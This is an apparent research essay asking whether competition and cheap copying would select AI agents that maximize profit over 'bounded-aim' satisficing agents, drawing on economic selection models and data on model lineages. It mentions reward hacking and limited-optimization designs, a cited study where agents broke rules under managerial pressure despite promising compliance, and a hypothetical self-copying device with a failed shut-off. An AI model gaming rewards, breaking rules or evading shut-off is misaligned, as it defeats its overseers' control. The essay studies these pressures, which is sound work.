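# Does cheap copying and fast iteration speed up selection among AI agents?

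## The claim that competition removes firms that do not maximize profit

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition removes firms that do not maximize profit. A firm that keeps passing up profitable opportunities earns less than its rivals, grows more slowly or loses money, and eventually closes or sells out to someone who will run it better. Winter (1987), in *Competition and Selection*, calls the idea a crutch, an informal defence of economic theories that assume firms optimize. According to this defence, it hardly matters if managers do not work out the most profitable price, because those who set prices far from it will soon go out of business.

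The same argument is now relevant to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks such as answering customers or writing software with little supervision. Some researchers would like agents to stop short of maximizing, because they think such agents would be safer. If such an agent earns slightly less than one that maximizes, competition might remove it. Anyone who holds an agent's files can copy it exactly at almost no cost, and developers release new versions within months. Firms cannot be copied exactly or revised this quickly, so a further question is whether cheap copying leads competition to remove such agents sooner.

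### Two customer-service agents

Imagine a phone company that uses AI agents to answer its customers and sell them upgrades. One agent is a maximizer: it always takes the option it expects to bring the most profit, so it pitches an upgrade whenever the pitch is worth more than the computing time it uses. The other agent has a sales target of twenty upgrades a day. Once it reaches twenty it goes on answering questions but stops selling. Say that the maximizer brings in $105 a day and the other agent $100, and that each costs $90 a day to run. (The figures are invented.)

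The second agent is a bounded-aim agent, an AI agent whose designers have made it stop at a good enough result or limit its effort, resources or side effects. The idea of stopping at a good enough result goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing. Simon (1978) explained in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* that a decision maker who has to search for options first forms an aspiration, the level an option must reach, and stops searching at the first option that reaches it. For example, a satisficer selling a house settles on a price and accepts the first offer that meets it, without finding out whether a later buyer would have paid more.

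Simon was describing people, who mostly cannot compute the best option even when one exists. He added that their aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. In the long run, a satisficer whose aspirations adjust this way might even choose as an optimizer would, once the optimizer takes the effort of searching into account.

The designers of bounded-aim agents have a different motive. They hope that reward hacking, where a system scores well by a route they did not intend, takes more optimization to find than the intended behaviour does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists satisficers among several designs with "limited optimization", along with quantilizers, which choose at random from the top few percent of actions. The paper leaves open whether such designs can be competitive, pending further experiments. A target that rose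 with every success, as Simon's aspirations do, would defeat much of the purpose of limiting optimization. The bounded-aim agent at the phone company therefore keeps its target at twenty and continues to forgo the five dollars a day.

### Alchian and Friedman

The evolutionary argument about firms owes much to Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Alchian argued that "maximize profit" is not a definite instruction when each action has many possible outcomes and the outcomes of different actions overlap. One plan may have a higher average profit but a wider spread than another, and neither is *the* maximum. So he set aside how managers reason and asked which firms stay in business. He answered that firms with realized positive profits survive, whether the profits came from calculation, habit or luck, and firms with losses disappear.

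Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict who will still be driving the next day, although none of the drivers knew. If the gasoline moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver changes course. He made the same point about wages. If wages rise and no employer responds, the firms that already happened to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than the others and better odds of surviving, so the average firm comes to use less labour.

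This part of the argument applies most directly to AI, because a population of agents can shift toward a behaviour that no individual agent has learned. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment around this idea in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Altered copies of profitable agents replaced bankrupt ones, and no agent was told how the market paid.

Alchian's standard for survival is low and relative. In a race the prize goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". Competition can select only from what firms have tried, which may not include the best course. Luck also plays a larger part than most people would guess, and a firm could last a century through luck. In a calculation Alchian borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the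 winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs are still playing.

Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion three years later, in an essay on the method of economics. He argued that firms behave *as if* they knew their costs and the demand for their goods and had calculated the most profitable output, much as an expert billiard player shoots as if he had solved the equations of motion. A firm's conduct might have any cause, including habit or chance. If it matches what a well-informed maximizer would choose, the business prospers and gains resources to expand. Otherwise, the business tends to lose resources and can keep going only with money from outside. Friedman concluded that economists may therefore assume maximization as a fair summary of what survival requires.

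Friedman relied even more on the record of predictions that economists had drawn from this assumption. Simon was unimpressed. Gary Becker had shown, for example, that many other decision rules, some of them quite irrational, also lead people generally to buy less of a good when its price rises, a pattern economists cite in support of the assumption. Simon knew of no aggregate data that only maximization could explain. He agreed with Alchian that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not maximum profits.

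Many economists nonetheless treated the two arguments as one, calling it "the Alchian-Friedman argument". Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, objected that Alchian had carefully rejected the thesis named after him, and that readers had accepted Friedman's interpretation of him uncritically. Alchian's text supports Kay's reading. Alchian even anticipated the reply that positive profit and maximum profit are the same under perfect competition, and he dismissed it as resting on "a very implausible assumption".

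The two men agree that results matter, motives do not, and firms that keep losing money fail. They disagree about how well a firm must perform to survive, and the survival of the phone company's agents depends on the answer. At the figures above, both agents cover their costs of $90 a day, so both pass Alchian's test. If rival companies cut their prices until each agent's revenue falls by 12%, the maximizer brings in $92.40 and still makes a profit, but the bounded-aim agent brings in $88 and runs at a loss. It trails the maximizer by the same proportion as before; only the competitive pressure on margins has changed. Knowing that an agent earns "slightly less" is therefore not enough to predict whether it will survive, and much of the formal work on firm selection examines when competition is strong enough to remove such firms.

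Friedman's argument also includes a slower form of selection. Before the price cuts, the maximizer makes a profit of $15 a day and the bounded-aim agent makes $10. If the company spends each agent's profit on running more agents of the same kind, the maximizers multiply faster, even if no agent goes bankrupt.

### Three conditions for selection

Biologists have a general account of such processes. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differing fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect those rates (heredity). Fitness here is the average number of copies a design has in the next period for each copy it has now. Lewontin later described the three conditions as necessary and sufficient for evolution by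 natural selection, in a wording that the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces.

Lewontin's conditions are very general. He required no particular mechanism of inheritance, so it can be cultural or genetic. He did not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria are growing in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, selection is occurring, because the slower strain makes up a shrinking share of the total even though both strains increase.

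That case shows the difference between disappearing and losing share, which the word "removes" tends to blur. With plenty of customers and computing power, the number of bounded-aim agents could rise every month while their share of the work shrank. This is milder than bankruptcy, but if it went on long enough, nearly every customer would be talking to a maximizer.

Firms fit the three conditions loosely. They vary, and some do better than others, but they do not have offspring. Alchian proposed imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, innovation as that of mutation, and positive profit as that of natural selection. Managers copy what they can see of a successful rival, such as its usual markup or its advertising policy, without knowing which of these made it successful. They also make mistakes in copying, which Alchian counted among the sources of innovation. An AI agent's files,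 by contrast, can be copied exactly, including whatever made the agent profitable, even if nobody knows what that was.

### What gets copied

"AI agent" can mean several things, and it matters which of them is multiplying. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) had to distinguish these meanings to examine how an agent could prove its identity to a bank or another company. The model is a trained network stored as a file of numbers called weights, and it stays the same until someone retrains it. An agent configuration is a model together with the instructions, tools and software that make it act as an agent. A running copy is one working instance of a configuration, and it uses computing power for as long as it runs. One configuration may have thousands of running copies at once.

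The phone company's two agents could share a model and differ by a single sentence in their instructions. If the company then drops the bounded-aim agent and gives its work to the other, that configuration goes out of use, but the model has as many running copies as before. Anyone could restore the missing sentence with a text editor, whereas a bankrupt firm is much harder to bring back. If the developer has instead trained the limit into the weights, the two agents run on different models, and when one agent takes over the other's work, the other's model loses running copies.

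Individual copies of an agent start and stop running with demand, so whether one copy survives is weak evidence about selection. The more useful unit is the lineage, which is a design and all the copies and modified versions descended from it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses the word in much this way, for both the deployed copies of a model family and the successive versions of a configuration.

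Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a person or an AI can copy an agent's weights alone, its weights and instructions, or its entire conversation so far. They also note that copied weights do nothing until someone supplies the computing power to run them. Copying the files is cheap, but each running copy of the phone company's agents still costs $90 a day, and only running copies serve customers and bring in money.

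Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, a corporation that humans own and AIs run, and they expect competition to select among such corporations. They argue that if a corporation's AI managers work at cross purposes, it will squander its assets until it can no longer buy the computing power they need, and then it "dies". They liken this to what already happens among ordinary firms. The argument is plausible, but it is Alchian's version rather than Friedman's, because competition removes the corporations that run out of money. A corporation run by a well-organized agent with bounded aims would survive if it covered its costs.

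### Two effects that cheap copying could have

Selection requires successful ways of acting to be copied, and it takes time. Firms imitate each other badly and can take decades to fail. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), which compares AI agents with human employees, notes that an organization can copy a successful AI system into many settings at once and that developers can modify AI systems orders of magnitude faster than human abilities change. If the same contrast holds between AI agents and firms, selection could be faster among agents, and a disadvantage too small to matter among firms might matter a good deal. Dan Hendrycks has argued more broadly that AI systems will in time meet all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

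But Lewontin's second condition requires only that designs multiply at different rates, for any reason. A firm's growth depends fairly closely on its earnings, because expansion takes money, which has to come from profits or from investors who expect profits. An AI design can multiply for other reasons. A phone manufacturer might install the bounded-aim agent on ten million handsets because its lawyers prefer an agent that stops selling at an appropriate point. The design would then have ten million copies before it had earned anything. Friedman allowed that outside money could keep an unprofitable business going. That money has to cover a firm's whole business, including staff and premises, but only the computing for the agent on the handsets.

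The theory of the firm alone does not establish which of these effects is stronger. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes how competition shapes the agents that companies train and deploy as an important question that economists have the tools to answer.

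## What the models of firm selection assume and what they prove

Friedman described where selection among firms should lead, but he did not model how an industry gets there. Sidney Winter began to do so in 1959. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked when competition would leave only firms that behave as maximizers. He studied simple models of an evolving industry and found that the answer depended heavily on his assumptions. Winter (2016) recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that Friedman had not mentioned several of the assumptions that mattered. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, observed that economists still often quote Friedman's essay, while Winter's critique is less well known.

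Profits can change what a population does only if the firms that grow keep doing what made them grow, an assumption that can go unstated. Friedman allowed that a firm's conduct might come from chance. Suppose each of the phone company's agents tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to maximize that day or stop at twenty sales. The agents that maximized yesterday earned more, so the company runs more copies of them today. But the copies toss coins too, so half of them stop at twenty, and the population behaves as it did before.

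Real firms do have habits of this kind. In the 1950s and 1960s, Herbert Simon and his colleagues at Carnegie Tech observed how large companies set their prices, output and mix of inputs. According to Winter, they found that managers mostly followed standard operating procedures instead of working out the best choice case by case.

But firms can also learn. Schwesinger (2013), in *Natural and Economic Selection*, argues that selection among firms needs a good deal of inertia, and doubts that firms have enough. A struggling firm can copy a competitor's pricing rule and recover, so the rule spreads without any firm closing. This can be much faster than waiting for bankruptcies. But managers' psychology biases what they choose to imitate, so bad rules can spread this way too.

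### An industry of satisficers

Winter's *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971) combined selection with Simon's account of how managers decide. His firms are satisficers, meaning they look for a new method only when the current one brings in too little profit. Profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones contract.

An industry like this can get stuck with an inefficient method. Say that every firm makes its product for $10 a unit and that the price has settled at $10. No firm is losing money, so none searches for a better method. A method that costs $8 a unit may exist, but no one will find it. Winter therefore had to assume an "innovating remnant", a few firms that keep trying new methods even when nothing is wrong. Once one of them finds the $8 method, it earns $2 on every unit and expands. The extra output pushes the price below $10, and the other firms begin to lose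 money. Some find the cheaper method and others shrink, until the price reaches $8.

In outline, Winter's theorem is that such an industry ends in the textbook competitive equilibrium, in which the firms still producing use the best available method and just break even. This requires successful firms to keep their methods, profitable firms to expand, and somebody to eventually come across the best method, but it doesn't require any firm to maximize profit.

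Under the theorem, satisficing firms can survive by changing their methods whenever they lose money. The phone company's bounded-aim agent is less secure because its target is fixed, which makes it comparable to the $10 method rather than to the firm that uses it. The phone company could do very well by switching to maximizers, and the bounded-aim agent would then go out of use. But if no company ran or experimented with a maximizer, bounded-aim agents could last indefinitely, even in a fiercely competitive market.

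*An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) developed these ideas into a general alternative to orthodox theory. Its firms have capabilities and decision rules, and they search for better ones. The most profitable firms tend to drive the others out of business. Nelson and Winter used simulations and Markov processes, in which the probabilities of an industry's next state depend only on its present state. They could then follow an industry as it changed, while orthodox theory concentrates on the equilibrium. They also identified a problem with using selection to defend orthodox theory. The rule that earns most under one set of market conditions may not earn most under another, and firms change those conditions as they grow or shrink.

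### Returns and patience

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) analyses selection in a whole economy, where prices respond to what firms produce. Each firm in the main model has one owner and cannot borrow. It buys inputs with money kept from earlier sales and sells its output one period later. The owner spends part of the revenue on consumption and leaves the rest in the firm. Some firms, called maximizers, get as much revenue as possible from the funds they have, while others follow different rules.

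The outcome depends on two numbers for each firm. The return, R, is the revenue next period from each dollar spent on inputs now. The discount factor, β, is the weight the owner gives to consumption next period compared with consumption now. An owner with a β of 0.97 is more patient than one with a β of 0.95 and leaves more money in the firm.

Blume and Easley's main theorem compares any two firms, h and k, using the ratio of k's β × R to h's in each period. If the running product of these ratios falls toward zero over time, so do k's share of all the capital in the economy and the consumption of k's owner.

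In the proof, each owner saves until a dollar spent today is worth as much as the discounted return on that dollar tomorrow. If h offers the better discounted return in every period, its owner keeps postponing consumption more than k's owner does. Output is limited, so h's owner cannot consume more without limit, and the gap between the two owners can keep widening only if k's owner consumes less and less. k's owner does this voluntarily, because running down a firm with poor returns is the best plan available.

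The arithmetic is simplest with logarithmic utility, which Blume and Easley use in their examples. Under it, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Each owner then reinvests the fraction β of revenue, so a firm's capital multiplies by β × R each period. In the table, a maximizer has a fixed return of 1.10, another firm has a fixed return of 1.08, and both start with the same capital.

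| | Maximizer's growth per period | Other firm's growth per period | Other firm's capital as a multiple of the maximizer's after 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally patient owners | 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045 | 0.95 × 1.08 = 1.026 | 0.16 |
| Other firm's owner more patient | 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045 | 0.97 × 1.08 = 1.048 | 1.28 |

If both firms are equally patient, the ratio of the other firm's capital to the maximizer's is multiplied by 1.08/1.10, or about 0.982, every period. After 100 periods, the other firm has 0.16 times as much capital as the maximizer, or about 14% of their combined capital. Its own capital has grown throughout, so this is the slower form of selection in Friedman's argument.

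The result reverses when the non-maximizer's owner is more patient. The maximizer still earns more on every dollar, but its owner takes more out. After 1,000 periods the non-maximizer has twelve times as much capital. The two firms would have stayed level if the more patient owner's discount factor had been only slightly lower, about 0.968 instead of 0.97.

Several corollaries cover special cases. If two firms have equally patient owners, a maximizer drives out a firm that never gets more revenue from the same funds and keeps falling short by at least some fixed percentage indefinitely. A firm that makes mistakes for a while and then stops can survive. If both firms maximize and neither has much higher returns in the long run, which one survives depends only on how patient their owners are.

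Two phone companies could face the same trade-off. One runs maximizers, which bring in $105 a day each, and spends 90% of that revenue on running agents. The other runs bounded-aim agents, which bring in $100 a day each, and spends 94.5%. Both put $94.50 per agent back into running agents each day, so both grow at the same rate. The second company's owners absorb the five-dollar loss by taking less money out. This example leaves open whether owners would accept that for long.

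A firm can also survive because no other firm makes its product. If two firms have equally patient owners and each is the only producer of some good, neither can disappear, whatever rules they follow. As one shrank, its good would become scarce, and the price would rise until the firm's return recovered.

### When growth changes which firms do best

If one firm's return is always higher than the others', the theorem implies that firm wins. But returns depend on prices, which depend on how much capital each firm has. Blume and Easley found that this feedback can keep an economy from ever settling down, even if every firm maximizes.

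In one example, one firm mainly makes good x and another mainly makes good y. Consumers want the two goods in fairly fixed proportions, like phones and chargers. If the first firm has too much capital, it makes so much x that the price falls sharply, and the firm takes a large loss and has to cut back. In the next period, there is too much y, and the second firm takes the loss. When consumers are reluctant enough to substitute one good for the other, these swings never stop, and for some values they become chaotic.

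Another example has four firms, two of them inefficient. From one unit of input, firm 1 makes 1 unit of x and 0.1 of y, firm 2 makes 0.05 of x and 1 of y, and firm 3 makes 0.9 of x and 0.15 of y. Firm 3 is inefficient because splitting the input between firms 1 and 2 in the right proportion would yield the same 0.9 of x and about 0.19 of y. Firm 4 is inefficient in the same way. Yet when consumers want x and y in nearly fixed proportions, firms 1 and 2 disappear and only the inefficient firms remain.

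This is probably because firms 1 and 2 are specialists, and price swings hurt specialists most. Growth compounds, so a firm that loses half its capital has to double what is left to recover. Blume and Easley note that if firms 1 and 2 merged, the combined firm could divide its capital sensibly and would drive out the other two. They also tried starting with only the inefficient firms and then letting an entrepreneur discover firm 1's technology. The entrepreneur lost everything, even when starting with a third of the economy's capital.

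These examples need strongly complementary goods and an economy without lending, so they show what can happen, not what usually happens. They also involve firms with different technologies. Among firms that share a technology and have equally patient owners, the theorem still implies that selection favours the one that earns more. If the phone company's two agents differ only in their instructions, they are about as close to that case as two competitors can be.

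### Why outside investors weaken the result

A firm in the main model can spend only what it has kept from its own sales. Economists who defend the market selection hypothesis often add that investors speed up selection by refusing money to firms that do not maximize profit. When Blume and Easley added investors to the model, they found that this can happen but doesn't have to.

If every investor forecasts prices and returns correctly, inefficient firms get no money and never open. The hypothesis is then true, but only because investors rejected the inefficient firms before they could compete. Blume and Easley remark that no real selection occurs in such a market.

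A firm that does not maximize profits lasts as long as somebody with money believes in it. Selection therefore acts on investors, and only if some of them are wrong. So Blume and Easley asked whether investors with mistaken beliefs lose their money to those with better ones.

They constructed a case in which this does not happen. One investor always expects the prices that would hold if everyone forecast correctly. The other has mistaken beliefs and always puts 87.5% of savings into technology 1 and the rest into technology 3, which is a worse version of technology 2. The mistaken investor loses money on technology 3. But the better-informed investor happens to put too little into technology 1, so its output is scarce and its return is high. The mistaken investor earns enough there to make up for the loss.

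The better-informed investor ends up with all the wealth only if they start with at least 99.94% of it. Otherwise the mistaken investor's share keeps fluctuating between about 29% and 62%, and the inefficient firm never runs out of funding.

This case depends on the investment rule Blume and Easley chose, and they say that similar rules can give the opposite result. They also show that, with logarithmic utility and equal patience, an investor who forecasts correctly whatever anyone else does will drive out one who backs only non-maximizing firms. They doubt that such investors exist, since an investor like this would have to predict every other investor's mistakes. Regardless of the example's details, a firm's own profits no longer determine how fast it grows once outsiders can supply the money.

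### Gaining by hurting rivals

The firms in these models take prices as given. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, pointed out that a firm large enough to move prices can also outlast a maximizer by giving up some profit in a way that costs its competitors more. This behavior, which biologists call spite, lowers the firm's own chances of survival but lowers its competitors' chances further.

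In an invented example, two firms share a market in which the price in dollars is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs $10 to make. If each firm maximizes its profit given the other's output, both produce 30 units, the price is $40, and each makes $900. If one firm then raises its output to 45 units, the price falls to $25, and that firm makes $675 while the other makes $450. The other firm's best response is to cut its output to 22.5 units, which raises its own profit to about $506 and the aggressive firm's to about $1,012. If selection depends on which firm makes more, it favors the aggressive firm over the one that maximizes its profit.

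Schaffer's argument disproves the idea that maximizers are always the best survivors, but it doesn't help the case for bounded-aim agents. An agent that stops selling at a target is the opposite of spiteful, because it leaves customers to its rivals. In the same market, a firm that held its output to 20 would make $800 instead of $900, and its competitor's profit would rise from $900 to $1,200. Restraint costs the firm $100 but leaves it $400 behind its competitor, so market power can increase the disadvantage from a small sacrifice.

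The effect depends on having few competitors. In a market with thousands of small firms, none can move the price enough to noticeably hurt or help the others.

### Survival and profit can conflict

Blume and Easley's economy has no random shocks. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, made such shocks central to their model and concluded that a firm that maximizes profit is certain to fail eventually, while many firms that do not maximize profit have a chance of lasting forever.

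Profit here means what investors care about, the expected value of all the money a firm will ever pay out, with later payments discounted. The firm's capital is what it started with, plus everything it has earned, minus everything it has paid out. Its earnings vary randomly around an average, and it fails if its capital reaches zero.

Money left in a firm helps it survive, but the owners don't have it until the firm pays it out. Dutta and Radner assume that returns diminish, so each extra dollar of capital adds less than the one before. Above some level of capital, the owners gain more from withdrawing a dollar than from leaving it in the firm. A firm that maximizes value to its owners therefore pays out everything above that level. Because its capital never exceeds this limit, there is always some chance of a run of losses long enough to ruin it, and given unlimited time such a run will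 happen.

A hypothetical firm has $100,000 in reserve and earns $10,000 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000. If it pays out $8,000 a month, its reserve grows by $2,000 a month on average, and the standard formula for this kind of random process gives it about a 63% chance of never running out of money. If it instead paid out everything above $100,000, it would be certain to run out eventually.

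Investors in the model want the best return they can get, but they may still fund a firm that does not maximize. If they are competing to lend and the going rate is below what the best firms could pay, an entrepreneur can offer the going rate and use what is left over to run the firm more cautiously than a maximizer would. If new firms vary enough in their behaviour, then after a long time nearly all surviving firms do not maximize, even though new maximizers keep arriving.

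In this model, firms outlast the maximizer by paying out less. A bounded-aim agent earns less than a maximizer, which raises its risk of ruin. If the firm above earned $9,500 a month instead of $10,000 and still paid out $8,000, its risk of eventual ruin would rise from 37% to 47%. Dutta and Radner's result would help a bounded-aim agent only if its owner also kept a larger reserve.

The result also treats failure as final, which it need not be for an agent whose files are still on a disk.

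Dutta and Radner ask which firms survive in the very long run, while Blume and Easley ask which hold the capital. In both models, a firm's fate depends on how much it earns and how much of those earnings it keeps in the business, whereas Friedman's argument was only about how much it earns.

### What the data on firms show

If selection worked in the simplest way, the more profitable or productive firms in an industry would reliably grow faster. Researchers have not always found this pattern, according to *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2014), which cites Coad (2007), Bottazzi et al. (2010), and Coad and Teruel (2013). This work led to the suggestion that selection acts on a combination of traits, such as a firm's financial performance and its inclination to reinvest profits. That fits Blume and Easley's theorem, in which patience matters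 as much as returns.

Holm and colleagues explain how a real effect of profit on growth could fail to appear in the data. They borrow a method that biologists use to study selection on several traits at once, which separates a trait's direct effect from the effects of traits that tend to accompany it. Suppose that, other things being equal, a firm one step more profitable grows 3% faster, and a firm that reinvests one step more grows 6% faster. If each step up in profitability tends to come with half a step less reinvestment, perhaps because successful owners pay themselves more, the two effects cancel, and a researcher who compared only profits and growth would find no connection.

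Hiring can also obscure the connection. A growing firm may have to offer higher wages to attract staff, which lowers its profits as it expands. An AI agent does not need to recruit anyone to run more copies of itself, but it does need computing power, whose price can also rise.

Size may also protect weak firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, a survey in the journal *Strategy Science*, describes William Barnett's theory that large organizations have institutional advantages that keep them going even when they compete poorly, whereas small ones have to be good to survive. Barnett therefore predicted that large survivors would put less competitive pressure on others, and his data supported the prediction. The survey also covers a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which performance depends on both skill and luck. If luck tends to persist and is occasionally extreme, the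 best performers after a while are mostly lucky firms, and selection can work against the most skilled ones.

The evidence counts against a strong, simple link between profit and growth, but it does not rule out selection among firms. Schwesinger is sceptical of selection as a general explanation in economics but thinks it may predict short-term changes in firms' market shares well. Ordinary firms probably experience a weak form of the selection in the models, with reinvestment, wages, size and luck often obscuring small differences in profit.

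### Six conditions

The models suggest six conditions for competition to leave only firms that maximize profit. If one of these conditions fails, other firms may survive, although a firm that forgoes profit could still lose for other reasons.

1. Decision rules last. A firm that grew by following a rule goes on following it after it has grown.
2. Rules spread faithfully. When a firm expands or others imitate it, the new operations follow the same rule, including any part of it that nobody has recognized as important.
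3. Growth depends on profit. Firms reinvest similar shares of what they earn, and outside money does not make up the difference for those that earn less.
4. The ranking of rules is stable. The rule that earns most while few firms use it still earns most after it has spread and changed prices, and no competitor is large enough to get ahead by damaging the firms that use it.
5. Selection has enough time. The other conditions hold for as long as it takes a small difference in growth to compound into a large difference in share.
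6. A maximizer is present. At least one firm already follows the most profitable rule, or some firms keep experimenting until one of them finds it.

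## Whether copying an AI agent is reproduction in the required sense

Selection requires rules to spread faithfully, which is hard for firms. Suppose the phone company has one shop that does unusually well and wants nine more like it. It can give the new managers the same handbook, price list and shelving, but it can't pass on a habit that nobody has noticed, such as asking customers what they dislike about their current phone before showing them a new one.

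Economists call a group's shared ways of working its routines, and Nelson and Winter described them as the genes of firms. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) examines how far the comparison holds. It defines a routine as a disposition of a group, so an office closed for the weekend still has its routines. A routine depends on many people's habits fitting together, and some of the knowledge involved is tacit, which means people can't write it down. Firms therefore copy routines by hiring a rival's employees, bringing in consultants or imitating what they can see. The new group builds up its own habits until it does something similar.

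Hodgson and Knudsen still count routines as replicators, because the original helps cause the copy, supplies the information for it, resembles it and continues to exist beside it. They concede that routines don't last nearly as long as genes and are copied far less faithfully, and they leave it to empirical research whether the copying is good enough for selection to work.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, was more pessimistic. Companies compete, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new companies, but much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who cannot be copied. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can accumulate for only about four generations. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters, so its traits can last for millions of generations. Yudkowsky compared bankruptcy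 to stars burning out. Long-lived stars are more likely to be in the sky at any given time, but later stars do not inherit their longevity.

Successful firms also grow more than they multiply. The phone company with ten shops is still one company, only larger. Growth still spreads a routine as well as reproduction does if the new shops work like the old one, but the routine could change each time a shop opens.

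Yudkowsky was asking whether selection could build complex things, which takes many generations of faithful copying. A reader replied under the post that selection can have drastic results without building anything. The reader's example was a self-copying nanobot with a failed shut-off circuit, which would only have to make more copies than the others. The contest between a maximizer and an agent that stops at twenty sales is similar, since developers can already build both and selection only has to change how common each one is.

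### How much poor copying slows selection

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect copying. For a population of running copies, it is:

W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

- z is the trait of one running copy, here 1 for a maximizer and 0 for a bounded-aim agent.
- Z is the average of z over the population, which is the maximizers' share.
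- ΔZ is the change in that share from one period to the next.
- w is a running copy's fitness, the number of copies it has in the next period.
- W is the average fitness.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of w × z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive if maximizers have more copies than other agents do.
- Δz is the average trait of a running copy's own copies, minus its own trait. It is zero if copying is perfect.
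- E means the average over the whole population.

Suppose half the agents are maximizers with a growth advantage, s, of 5%, so a maximizer has 1.05 copies in the next period for every one that a bounded-aim agent has. Average fitness is 1.025. The average of w × z is 0.525, and the product of the two averages is 1.025 × 0.5 = 0.5125, so the covariance is 0.0125. With perfect copying, the last term of the equation is zero and ΔZ is 0.0125/1.025 = 0.0122, so the maximizers' share rises from 50% to 51.2%.

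If each new copy switches to the other type with probability e, a maximizer's copies have an average trait of 1 − e, so its Δz is −e, while a bounded-aim agent's Δz is +e. The last term becomes 0.5 × 1.05 × (−e) + 0.5 × 1 × e, which is −0.025e. Adding the covariance gives 0.0125 × (1 − 2e), so copying errors multiply the gain by 1 − 2e.

| Chance that a copy switches type (e) | Maximizers' gain in the first period, in points | Share at which maximizers settle |
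|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.22 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 1.20 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 50.3% |

An error rate of 1% hardly affects the first period, but the maximizers' share stops rising at 83%. As they become more common, more of their copies turn into bounded-aim agents, until these losses equal the gains from selection. At an error rate of 10%, the maximizers' share barely passes half. At 50%, a copy is equally likely to be either type, whatever its parent was, so selection has no effect.

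The factor 1 − 2e is also the difference between the two designs' copies as a fraction of the difference between the designs themselves. Researchers can measure it by training two models to behave differently and then comparing the models that descend from them.

### Four ways an AI design spreads

| Way of spreading | What it costs | How close the copy is |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Storage and a download | Identical |
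| Copying instructions and tools | Almost nothing | Identical text, but its effect depends on the model |
| Fine-tuning a descendant | From a few hours on one rented chip to much larger training runs | Most traits stay close to the parent's, and some shift |
| Training on another model's outputs | Generating the outputs, then a training run | Some traits carry over, to very different degrees |

Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 32 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 64 gigabytes, which a fast office connection can download in about ten minutes. A computer can then check that every bit matches the original, so e is zero for any trait determined entirely by the weights.

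Identical copies can become different if each keeps its own memories. Carl Shulman considered this problem for software copies of human minds, which would start with the same motives and loyalties but might change with experience. He suggested that they could consent to deletion after a limited time. An operator can clear an AI agent's memory and restart it from the saved file.

Instructions are even easier to copy, since they may be only a few pages of text. Developers share many of them as skills, packages that extend what an agent can do and usually centre on one file of instructions, often with code in it. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) reports over two million listings on a single marketplace, four times as many as six months earlier. Skills circulate without version control or any record of which came from which, so people mostly reuse them by copying the file and editing it.

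The same text can have different effects on different models. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open models the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same memories of three occasions when it had refused to cut corners. They then tested each model in situations where, for example, a manager pressed it to break a rule. Over 5,760 runs in 12 regulated fields, every model stated beforehand that it would follow the rules, but replacing one model with another significantly changed the agent's behaviour under pressure in some cases and not in others. The description and memories made one model much more compliant and had a negligible effect on the other two.

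If the phone company moves its instruction to stop at twenty sales to a new model, it should therefore check the sales records to see whether the agent stops, because asking the agent would reveal very little.

### Family trees of fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples and produces a descendant with somewhat different weights. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied how such descendants spread on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They collected records of 1.86 million models and built family trees from the entries in which uploaders name a model's parent.

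One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has eighteen children. Five are fine-tuned versions, and the rest are quantizations, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the children have descendants, and one has many more than the other. Designs on the site multiply at different rates, but the records do not show whether those with more descendants earn more.

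Models in the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do, but they also change quickly. A child has a different licence from its parent in 15% of cases and a different main task, such as translation or image classification, in 23%. Siblings are also more alike than parent and child. Random copying errors would produce the opposite, because each sibling would have its own errors and so be closer to the parent than to the other sibling. Fine-tuning must therefore be moving many children in the same direction.

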